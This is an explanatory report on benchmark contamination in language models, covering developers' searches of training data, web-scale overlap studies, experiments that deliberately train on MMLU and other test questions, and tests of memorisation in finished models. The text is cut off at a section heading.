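OpenAI found in this check that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had entered the training data by mistake, and it left that benchmark out of its results. It did not check the fine-tuning data, which it considered unlikely to contain any particular question because of its small size.

### Meta's check on Llama 2

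Meta searched all of Llama 2's training data in about seven hours, using roughly 1,500 processor cores. The search counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data, which excludes stray phrases like the one in the price-cut article. Of 14,042 MMLU questions, 2,180 (15.5%) had at least a fifth of their tokens in such runs, and 1,536 (10.9%) had at least four fifths. Li and colleagues' contamination report gives over 16% instead of 15.5%.

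The largest Llama 2 model answered 78.2% of the dirty questions correctly and 67.7% of the others. The gap was much wider in the humanities, at 85.8% against 62.7%. If the dirty questions were as hard as the rest, the formula from the first section implies that the model had memorised about a third of them across MMLU and about 62% of those in the humanities. The same calculation gives about 27% for the smallest model in the humanities, which fits the idea that larger models memorise more.

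The effect on the reported score was small because most questions were clean. The largest model scored 68.9% on the whole test and 68.0% on the clean questions, which had less than a fifth of their tokens matched.

However, the dirty questions may well have been easier. MMLU's high-school history questions, part of its humanities category, often begin with a long extract from a historical document. That extract may appear on hundreds of web pages that don't include the question. A search would then mark the question as dirty because of the extract, and a model might answer correctly because it had learned the history. Meta's researchers acknowledge this problem with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about web passages, but they do not break down the MMLU matches by subject.

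For Llama 3, Meta later searched the training text for 8-token sequences from the test questions, largely following Singh and colleagues' advice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta left benchmarks out of its table of contamination results when the estimated gain from contamination was erratic or statistically insignificant. This avoids publishing uninformative estimates, but the omitted benchmarks may still be contaminated.

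### The Aquila2-34B disclosure

In 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) found that the pretraining data for its Aquila2-34B model contained all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

BAAI's web page for the chat version of the model, *AquilaChat2-34B*, explains how GSM8K test questions got into the model's training data. A team that BAAI had worked with several times recommended a mathematics dataset of more than two million examples. The team had removed duplicates and checked the data's quality, but had not looked for GSM8K test questions. These questions made up less than 0.07% of the dataset, so someone reading a sample could easily have missed them.

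After withdrawing its GSM8K results, BAAI searched all two trillion tokens of its training data for questions from 21 other tests, including MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU. The page does not describe the matching rule or give the results of that search, so readers have no rates to compare with Meta's. BAAI withdrew only the GSM8K scores, so it presumably found nothing as serious for the other tests.

A user called bpHigh later added both versions of the model to a public database of contamination reports in *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*, citing BAAI's own pages as evidence. Outsiders might not have discovered the leak by testing the model. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Aquila2-34B did not reproduce GSM8K's answer format, probably because someone had reformatted the examples before training.

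In this case, searching crawls of the public web would not have shown that BAAI had trained on the test questions, because they came from a dataset that another team had supplied.

### A search of the public web

For their contamination report, Li and colleagues searched the public web because most developers do not release their training data. They assumed that a question on a page in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was probably in the training data of models that used the archive.

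Li and colleagues first combined each question with its correct answer, leaving out the wrong options, and searched for the result on Bing. For example, one MMLU question asks what flaw some people saw in Anderson's ACT theory, a theory of how the mind works. The query was a complete sentence stating that they considered the theory untestable and of uncertain scientific value. When Bing found a matching page, Li and colleagues checked whether Common Crawl had archived its address, so they did not have to search the archive's full text. The MMLU searches cost about $110, including trial runs.

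The study used METEOR, a score designed for comparing translations, to decide whether a page matched. METEOR accepts different forms of a word and small insertions, and the version used in the study penalises words in the wrong order. A question counted as contaminated if its METEOR recall, which measures how much of the query the page covers, was above 0.75 and the matching words fell within a stretch no more than twice the length of the query.

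| | MMLU test split | C-Eval validation split |
|---|---|---|
| Questions searched | 13,987 | 1,346 |
| On an archived page | 4,077 (29.1%) | 616 (45.8%) |
| Question only | 678 (4.8%) | 69 (5.1%) |
| Question and answer | 3,399 (24.3%) | 547 (40.6%) |

WinoGrande, a benchmark that people wrote from scratch, had a contamination rate of only 1.1%. This supports the view that exam questions leak because people share them for study.

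The question-and-answer counts are probably somewhat too high. The method seems to include pages that list all four options without marking any, because they contain the text of the correct answer. A model could not learn from such a page which option is right.

Li and colleagues also found that blocking the pages on MMLU's list of sources would have prevented only 1.5% of the MMLU contamination they found, while blocking the entire websites that host them would have prevented 21%.

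Their method gave an MMLU contamination rate of 9.7% for the period up to 2020, which matches Llama 2's training data. This is close to Meta's figure for heavily matched questions. The agreement is reassuring, although the two searches may not have matched the same questions.

### What the accuracy gaps mean

Li and colleagues then compared models' accuracy on clean and contaminated questions. The differences on MMLU were small. On questions that appeared with their answers, 15 models scored between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than on clean questions, and about 0.2 points higher on average. Some of the gaps on C-Eval were much larger.

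| Model | Clean questions | Question and answer online | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2 | 81.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2 | 62.9 | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1 | 58.9 | +3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.6 | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2 | 46.1 | −1.1 |

(Figures are percentages, with gaps in percentage points.)

The standard error of each gap is roughly 2.5 to 3 points, so Yi's gap is far too large to be chance. Qwen's probably isn't chance either, but the other three could be. Yi scored about 5.9 points higher on all the questions than on the clean ones alone, which is a reasonable estimate of how much contamination inflated its score if the clean and contaminated questions were equally hard.

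The copied questions may have been easier than the others, because widely copied questions tend to cover popular topics. Mistral did slightly worse on them, which suggests they were not easier for every model. But Li and colleagues treat Mistral as an English-only model, so it may not have been trained on enough Chinese text to benefit from a topic's popularity in China.

Qwen and Baichuan2 are a better comparison, because they are about the same size as Yi and were also trained on a lot of Chinese text. Popular topics should have helped all three by similar amounts, yet Yi's gap is more than twice Qwen's and nearly four times Baichuan2's. This suggests that Yi had trained on more of the questions or had memorised them better. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody outside the company could search Yi's training data.

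On MMLU, all 15 models did worse on questions that appeared online without their answers than on clean questions, by as much as 15 points. Seeing a question without its answer is unlikely to lower a model's score that much. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder, which would explain why nobody had posted a solution. They also conclude that question-only contamination gives models no advantage, but if the questions are harder, the difficulty could hide a modest benefit.

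In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that contamination "does not necessarily lead to increased model metrics". In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they stress that the impact can be significant, although the main C-Eval and MMLU results are the same. The earlier wording is closer to what the comparison can support. To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to remove the matched questions and retrain the model.

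### Rates by corpus and crawl date

Xu and colleagues built Infini-gram mini, which made it practical to search far more text than before. It uses a compressed index of a kind biologists use to search genomes. The index takes up less than half the space of the original text and can count a phrase across many terabytes in seconds. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including two well-known training corpora and several recent web crawls.

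Infini-gram mini's results appear in its *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online table that grows as new crawls come out. The table lists MMLU but not C-Eval or CMMLU, though anyone can submit a benchmark for checking.

| Text searched | MMLU questions found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's pretraining data (OpenAI) | About 0.6% |
| Llama 2's pretraining data (*Llama 2*) | 10.9% at the 80% threshold |
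| Archived web pages up to October 2023 (Li and colleagues) | 29.1% |
| The Pile, a corpus from 2020 (Infini-gram mini) | 13.2% |
| DCLM-baseline, a corpus of web text up to 2022 (Infini-gram mini) | 28.4% |
| Six web crawls from 2025, in order (Infini-gram mini) | 13.5%, 9.0%, 12.1%, 11.5%, 11.7%, 9.2% |

The rate for DCLM-baseline is close to Li and colleagues' rate for the web as a whole, even though one team searched for exact text and the other used a search engine. A figure of somewhat over a quarter therefore seems reliable for English web text gathered over several years. It may be low, because Xu and colleagues' search is case-sensitive and requires exact punctuation, so it misses copies with small differences. In their original analysis, they classed another 14% of MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline as suspicious.

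The 2025 crawls do not have higher rates than the older corpora, but this is not evidence that MMLU is disappearing from the web. Each crawl is a single snapshot, while DCLM-baseline is a high-quality selection from a decade of crawls. A developer who combines many crawls will collect every question that appears in any of them.

The share of GSM8K test questions found was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The jump probably comes from a few pages or files that contain most of the test. A developer could use five of the six crawls and include few GSM8K questions, then add about three quarters of the test by including the sixth.

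Xu and colleagues also had a language model examine the matches across all the benchmarks they searched. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without any answer. In the first 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. Between 1% and 3% of the matches were false, mostly for very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in unrelated dialogue.

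A benchmark's contamination rate can be substantial even when very few documents in the corpus match its questions. *FLUX* (2026) describes an n-gram search of about 62 million documents that flagged 243, or about four in a million. Of these, 117 contained a total of 322 matches to MMLU questions. The developers removed the flagged documents and described the remaining text as free of contamination, but an n-gram search cannot establish that, because it misses paraphrases.

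### Paraphrased questions in open corpora

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that such filters miss because they pose the same task as a test item in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training. They used embeddings to find the closest passages and then had a language model decide which were real duplicates.

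They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran the duplicates through filters that developers commonly use, and none removed more than 6.5%. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

The evidence that the filters failed is convincing, but the claim that nearly every problem has a duplicate is less certain. For each problem, the language model judged the 100 closest passages in each of five datasets. With 500 passages per problem, even a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated passages would find a false duplicate for most problems. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A stronger model then rechecked the accepted passages, which should have removed many of the errors.

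The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another programmer's function that does the same. This is a standard exercise, and a student who had practised it would not be cheating. The search did not cover MMLU, C-Eval or CMMLU, and the same definition would be hard to apply to them. Many of their questions test a single fact, so any textbook sentence that states the fact would answer the question. An embedding search of exam questions would need a narrower definition, such as a passage that asks the same question with the same options.

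### Models with secret training data

Most leading developers do not let outsiders search their training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none met the most basic requirement for comparing a test with the training data.

For these models, a search of the public web shows only what a developer could have collected. The share of MMLU in a model's own data could be lower than the 28% found in a public corpus, because the developer may have removed the benchmark questions before training, or higher, because some training data never appears on the public web. BAAI found the Aquila2-34B leak only because it could search its own data.

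Even a complete search would not show how often a model was trained on each question or how much of it the model retained. Developers can publish the results of their own searches, as OpenAI and Meta did, but outsiders cannot verify the figures. Outsiders can also test the finished model, which sometimes gives clear evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 6.9% of MMLU's test questions, with their options and correct answers, when none of them were in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for less than 0.1%.

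## Experiments that train models on test questions on purpose

Models often score higher on questions that appear in their training data, but those questions may be easier. To test whether training on the questions raises scores, researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data and measure how the score changes.

### How the experiments work

The most direct design compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on the test questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes an example in which researchers trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, for another 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They also trained a matched version for the same number of steps and tokens but without the SQuAD questions.

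Pythia's pretraining data may already have included SQuAD, so the comparison measures only the effect of the additional exposure. The same is true of any experiment that starts from an existing model. If the model has already memorised part of the test, the experiment will understate the full effect of contamination.

Researchers can also use a single model by dividing the questions at random, adding one group to the training data and holding the other back. The two groups should be about equally hard, so any gap in accuracy comes from exposure. The comparison works only if training on one question does not help with another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found near-duplicate questions in all the common benchmarks they examined, as well as questions that gave away the answers to others. They filtered out the near-duplicates before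 running their experiments.

The effect of training on a test question depends heavily on when it happens. A model trained on the question early in pretraining is then trained on a huge amount of other text, whereas one trained on it in late fine-tuning may get little or no further training. Most of the early experiments tested only late exposure because pretraining is expensive.

### Training on the test last

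Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, further trained four finished models on data that revealed progressively more about the tests. They began with MMLU's training set, which consists of multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. They then added the training sets of all the other benchmarks in the study, the prompts used for testing, and finally the test questions.

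| Further training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | phi-1.5 1.3B | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 42.9 | 26.5 | 43.0 |
| MMLU's training set | 35.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 51.6 |
| All training sets | 35.1 | 45.2 | 44.9 | 52.2 |
| All training sets, with test prompts | 36.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| The same plus all test sets | 52.3 | 75.1 | 87.3 | 96.3 |

(MMLU scores in percent. "1.3B" means 1.3 billion parameters.)

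Comparing the last two rows gives the best estimate of how much the test questions themselves added, because the other training data was the same. The gain was 16 points for GPT-Neo and 40 for Llama 2. By the formula in the first section, GPT-Neo had memorised about 25% of the test and Llama 2 about 92%. With the test questions in its training data, phi-1.5 also beat the original LLaMA-65B, which is 50 times its size and scored 64.5%.

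Zhou and colleagues also trained the models on the benchmarks' training sets, without test questions or ordinary text, to see whether other abilities suffered. Llama 2's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) fell from 68.2% to 61.0%. The share of short programming problems it solved within ten attempts (HumanEval) fell from 26.8% to 8.5%, and its score for summarising articles (XSum) fell from 8.67 to 0.25. GPT-Neo's scores changed very little.

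Some of this loss probably reflected a change in how the model responded rather than lost ability. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama 2's summarising score recovered to 8.55, against 8.64 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but had never trained on the benchmark data. Its programming score recovered only to 20.7%, against 28.7% for the other copy. A developer who mixed benchmark data with plenty of ordinary text would probably see smaller losses, so normal scores on other tasks are not good evidence that a model hasn't trained on benchmark data.

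Much lighter exposure to test questions late in training can also have a large effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more than contamination did, to 61.2%.

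### Training on reworded questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested whether a model could benefit from training on copies of test questions that an n-gram filter would miss. They had a strong language model reword each MMLU question, checked the result for n-gram overlap with the original, and had the model reword it again if they found a match. They also made Chinese translations. They then trained two Llama 2 models on these versions for 16 passes and tested them on the original English questions.

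| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Original test questions | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded stem, original options | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Reworded stem and options | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| Chinese stem, original options | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| Chinese stem and options | 74.3 | 80.9 |

(MMLU scores in percent. The models without further training had five solved examples in the prompt; the others had none.)

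Leaving the answer options unchanged helped the models more than rewording them, probably because the models could recognise the text of the correct answer. But even with everything reworded, the 13B model matched GPT-4's score at the time. An n-gram filter that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that a test score is free of contamination.

Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on other exam questions for the same number of passes, so part of the gain, though probably the smaller part, may come from practice with the format. Practice without test questions raised Llama 2 7B's score by 9 to 13 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, while the fully reworded questions raised it by 37 points.

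### Training on translated questions

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated MMLU's test questions into seven languages. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B and one copy of Qwen1.5 7B on each translation for 36 passes, then tested all the copies in English.

They also devised a check for this kind of contamination. It replaces each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions, then shuffles the four. For example, the question about how many numbers are in the list 25 to 100 might have the options "76", "mitosis", "the Treaty of Versailles" and "negligence". Anyone who understands the question will find this version easier. But a model that has only memorised which answers are correct will have no basis for choosing, because all four are correct answers to some question.

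| Language of the training copy | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: options replaced | Qwen1.5: original | Qwen1.5: options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.8 | 90.1 | 60.1 | 77.6 |
| English | 98.0 | 81.0 | 97.9 | 80.6 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 62.8 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 36.5 | 76.1 | 68.7 |
| German | 65.3 | 29.5 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
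| Chinese | 71.1 | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 47.1 | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 42.7 | 62.3 | 66.7 |

(Scores in percent on the English questions.)

Training on the test questions in translation raised the English score for every language used. Yao and colleagues describe a consistent improvement of 5 to 10 points, but the gains in their table range from 1.4 to 17.4. European languages mostly helped more than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more vocabulary with English.

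In Yao and colleagues' experiment, training on a Chinese translation raised scores by only 7 or 8 points. Yang and colleagues' full Chinese translation raised Llama 2 7B's score by 29 points in fewer passes. Translation quality may explain part of the difference, since Yao and colleagues translated with Llama 3 8B and acknowledge that its translations were imperfect.

This route into training data could be common, because many benchmarks in other languages are translations of English ones. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of the individual language versions were translations from English. They say leakage between languages is still poorly understood.

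### How well the replaced-options check works

In these experiments, the check separated clean from contaminated models without error. Replacing the options raised the two clean models' scores by 26 and 17 points. Score changes for the 16 contaminated models ranged from a loss of 43 points to a gain of 4.

Confusion may not have caused all of the losses. The copy of Llama 3 trained on German questions scored 29.5% on the easier version, close to chance. Thirty-six passes over the same text may have damaged the model's ability to handle unfamiliar options. Yao and colleagues did not train a model for 36 passes on unrelated exam questions, which would have shown how much damage to expect.

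The check also gave a doubtful result on a real model. Yao and colleagues suspected Microsoft's Phi-2 of contamination because its score rose by only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 scored 23.8% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that had memorised much of MMLU would have done far better. More likely, the test setup did not suit Phi-2.

The main difficulty with current models is that one already scoring 90% can gain at most 10 points, so a small gain would not be suspicious. Yao and colleagues also tested only models that had trained on the whole benchmark. If a model had memorised a tenth of the questions, its improvement on the rest would probably hide the effect of memorisation.

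*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) extends this work to Arabic. It argues that evaluators still need a way to detect contamination from translated test questions without access to the training data, and explores comparing a model's behaviour on the same questions in different languages.

### Practising the format

A developer can raise an MMLU score considerably without using any test questions. The MMLU score of Aquila2-70B-Expr, a 70-billion-parameter model from BAAI, reportedly rose from 61.9% to 80.7% after brief further training on data derived from MMLU's training set. BAAI released the model in November 2023, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

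BAAI's own results table has neither figure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aquila2 Technical Report*, give the 70B model 53.9% on MMLU, so the reported jump remains unconfirmed. But they describe training that could produce such a jump. In the last stage of pretraining, they added academic datasets made for training models on specific tasks and turned factual material into questions and answers, with and without multiple-choice options. This stage accounted for 347 billion of the model's 1,269 billion training tokens, or about 27%.

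Training a model on multiple-choice questions is not contamination as long as none of the questions are in the test. It can teach the model to choose one of the listed options and reply with a letter, which a model trained mainly on web text may do badly even when it has learned the material. It may also teach the model some of the material.

Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA started close to 25% on MMLU, and training on the benchmark's training set raised their scores by 12 and 17 points. Phi-1.5, which started at 42.9%, gained only 3 points.

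Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on C³, a Chinese reading-comprehension benchmark. Training on MMLU's English training set raised the model's score from 37.7% to 78.1%, and adding the training sets of all the other benchmarks, including C³'s own, raised it only to 78.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from English questions, so the model had probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. Zhou and colleagues instead present the rise on C³ as an example of how leaked training sets distort scores.

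Practice should still help a model on a new exam in the same format, while memorised answers will not. A comparison between two models is still unfair if only one was trained on practice questions. A tester could correct for this by first fine-tuning both on the same practice questions.

A large set of practice questions may also contain test questions by accident. In a note on Hugging Face, BAAI traces the GSM8K leak in its 34B model to a mathematics dataset of this kind.

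### How models forget test questions

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, so they could control when and how often each question appeared. MMLU supplied about 22% of the questions, and six other benchmarks supplied the rest. The researchers held back 10,000 questions and inserted the others, with their correct answers, at random points in the training text.

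The experiments measured training length against a rule of thumb from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Contamination had a strong effect at that length.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
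| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

(Accuracy in percent. The paper gives the third dose as 36 copies in its text and 32 in its table.)

Four copies of each question raised the largest model's accuracy by 15.5 points. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the results for the 774-million-parameter model that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

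The effect shrank as the models trained on more text. Twelve copies of each test question gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but no detectable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

To test whether the model was forgetting, the researchers inserted all the copies of the test questions in one early stretch of training. The model's accuracy advantage on those questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then declined. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data, they found no remaining difference in accuracy, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

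*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment. The effect again grew with repetition and faded with further training, but this time 144 copies still had a detectable effect after the same amount of further training. The smallest number of copies did too, while the intermediate numbers did not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Heavy repetition may leave a small lasting advantage, but in both experiments most of the advantage disappeared.

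Forgetting depends on fresh text in later training. When Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after the contamination, the advantage from contamination levelled off above zero. They also found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training. Copies from the web are probably spread out similarly, because developers usually shuffle pretraining text. A single early burst of copies is therefore a favourable case for forgetting.

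A later experiment in the same study added four copies of each of four other benchmarks to the training data of a larger model, OLMo-7B, partway through its pretraining. Accuracy on those benchmarks immediately rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks showed no significant effect, and accuracy on the other two was still about 2 points too high.

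### Estimating forgetting in larger models

Bordt and colleagues could not afford to repeat the experiment on the largest models, so they estimated forgetting from a feature of the training method. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The share *S* of an update that directly survives after *n* further steps is

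$$S = (1-\lambda\gamma_1)(1-\lambda\gamma_2)\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_n)$$

where γ is the learning rate at each step, which sets the size of the update, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If γ is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. After 300,000 steps, about 5% of the original update remains.

Bordt and colleagues treat this formula as a conservative estimate of forgetting, because models in their experiments forgot questions faster than it predicts. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training and, assuming Meta used a weight decay of 0.1, that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the first 10%. The estimate gives little information about questions from the other 90% of Llama 3's training, some of which the model may also have forgotten.

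The formula includes only the direct contribution of each update. A question seen early in training can also influence the model indirectly by changing later updates, so Bordt and colleagues needed the experiments to support the estimate.

### Removing MMLU questions from real training data

The experiments described so far add test questions to training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports an experiment that removes them from DCLM-baseline, the web corpus in which Xu and colleagues later found 28% of MMLU's questions. The researchers looked for pages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its options, deleted the matching text, and trained a 7B model on the rest. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on the original data. The same procedure with HellaSwag changed the score on that benchmark from 77.9% to 78.4%.

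If the MMLU copies had been adding much to the score, removing them should have lowered it. An effect of a point or less can't be ruled out, because the scores of two training runs can differ by chance and the researchers lacked the resources to study this variation properly. But at this level of accuracy, a one-point effect would mean that the model had memorised only about 2% of the test.

The search flagged many passages that were not copies of test questions, and it would have missed reworded and translated ones. The models also trained on only about 280 billion of the corpus's 3.8 trillion tokens, so their training data probably included only a fraction of the copies. A longer training run would have included more copies, but also more fresh text to help the model forget them.

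*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the benchmarks' release dates instead. It examines PIT-4B, a series of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on text up to a later date than the one before. If published copies of MMLU were helping, the correct answers to its questions should have become more likely relative to the wrong ones once the training text extended past MMLU's release in 2020. No such change appeared for MMLU or for two other benchmarks.

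This is good evidence that publishing the benchmark file had little effect on these models. It is weaker evidence about contamination overall, because many MMLU questions were already on practice sites before 2020 and would have affected the earlier models too.

### What fine-tuning does to earlier contamination

A base model can appear to have forgotten test questions and still benefit from them later. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets during pretraining, but the base models showed no consistent gain. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the GSM8K questions in the first 500 steps, when its advantage was largest, and the advantage then disappeared.

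Later fine-tuning widened the gap again for most of the models. Fine-tuning on example answers widened it more than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A developer who compares only base models could therefore miss contamination that affects the finished product. The paper's error margins do not include variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

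*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require a written solution. Scores rose with the number of copies of the test set and with model size, and adding fresh data weakened the effect, much as Bordt and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning improved scores when contamination was light but lowered them when it was heavy, perhaps by disrupting the models' recall of memorized solutions.

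Neither paper tested MMLU. Weak memories could matter more on a four-option test, where a slight preference for the correct letter is enough to answer correctly, but these experiments do not show whether fine-tuning would strengthen that preference.

### Why the results differ

Differences in timing reconcile these results. Zhou, Yang and Yao and their colleagues trained models on the test questions at the very end of training and measured the scores immediately. In the Yang and Yao experiments, the models also went over the questions 16 or 36 times. The removal and release-date studies looked at a few copies scattered through much other text. Bordt and colleagues found both results in one OLMo-7B model, whose gain was 17 points immediately after exposure and about 2 points later.

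| Experiment | Exposure | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | 16 passes over reworded MMLU, at the end | +31 points |
| Yao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 36 passes over translated MMLU, at the end | +1 to +17 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-7B | 4 copies of other benchmarks, during pretraining | +17 points, falling to about +2 |
| *DataComp-LM*, 7B | Copies of MMLU already in web text | None detected |

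The amount of contaminated text is a poor predictor of its effect on scores. Sixteen passes over MMLU's test split come to about 22 million tokens, less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining corpus. That is enough to add more than 30 points to a small model's score at the end of training, but the same text might add almost nothing early in a long pretraining run.

When developers save exam-style material for the last stage of pretraining, as BAAI did with its academic datasets, the model has the least time to forget any test questions in it. So checking the final stages for test questions is probably more useful than checking the early web text equally carefully.

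C-Eval's test file contains questions without answers, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of training on questions alone. Zhou and colleagues mention this as a gap in their study. The results therefore apply more directly to MMLU and CMMLU, whose published files include the answers.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

The controlled pretraining experiments used models of up to about 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than some current ones. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies of a test question. They also train on more text, which helps them forget the question, but the amount of text has not always grown as fast as model size.

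DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. That is the Chinchilla ratio, at which Bordt and colleagues found strong effects from contamination. Many smaller models are trained on at least ten times as many tokens per parameter and should forget more of the test questions in their training data.

Bordt and colleagues also found that OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens of further training to forget test questions. OLMo-7B lost 87% of its gain from the questions over roughly 100 billion tokens, about three quarters of the Chinchilla-optimal number for a model its size. If the same relationship held for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would need about 24 trillion tokens to lose the same share, and only questions from the first quarter of its training would be followed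 by that much text.

This calculation extrapolates very far from two small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also uses only some of its parameters for each token, and if that smaller number is what matters, it would forget much faster. But the calculation shows that we can't conclude a frontier model has forgotten the test just because its training corpus was huge. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base evidently hadn't forgotten it, since it could recite some of MMLU.

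Stronger models would gain less because they miss fewer questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained their largest model on four copies of each question, it correctly answered about a third of the questions it would otherwise have missed, which raised its score by 15.5 points. If a model with a true accuracy of 90% gained the same share of its missed questions, its score would rise by about 3 points.

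## Tests of whether finished models remember the questions

Outsiders who can't inspect or control a model's training have to look for signs of memorization in what the finished model writes or in the probabilities it assigns. A correct answer is poor evidence because the model may have learned the subject. Reproducing the wrong options is better evidence. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which of ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage is not a connective tissue. Someone who knows anatomy can tell that the answer is muscle, but can't tell from anatomy that the writer chose cartilage instead of bone or fat, or put it last. A model that can supply such details has probably seen the question.

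### Hiding a wrong option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, tested whether models could reproduce a missing wrong option. They first discarded questions whose options were closely related to each other. In each remaining question, they replaced one wrong option with a blank and showed the model everything else, including the correct answer. They asked the model to fill in the blank without copying another option, then counted how often its text exactly matched the original. They hid only wrong options because a model could produce the correct one by answering the question.

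On MMLU, ChatGPT matched the missing option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. The introduction to the 2023 version instead lists ChatGPT at 57% and GPT-4 as only 1% better, but Deng and colleagues kept 52% and 57% in the abstract they published in 2024. Both models are now more than three years old.

Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its match rate rose to nearly 100%, so the test responds to heavy memorisation. But interpreting a rate of 52% also requires knowing how often a model would match the missing option on questions it had never seen.

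### Options that a model can guess

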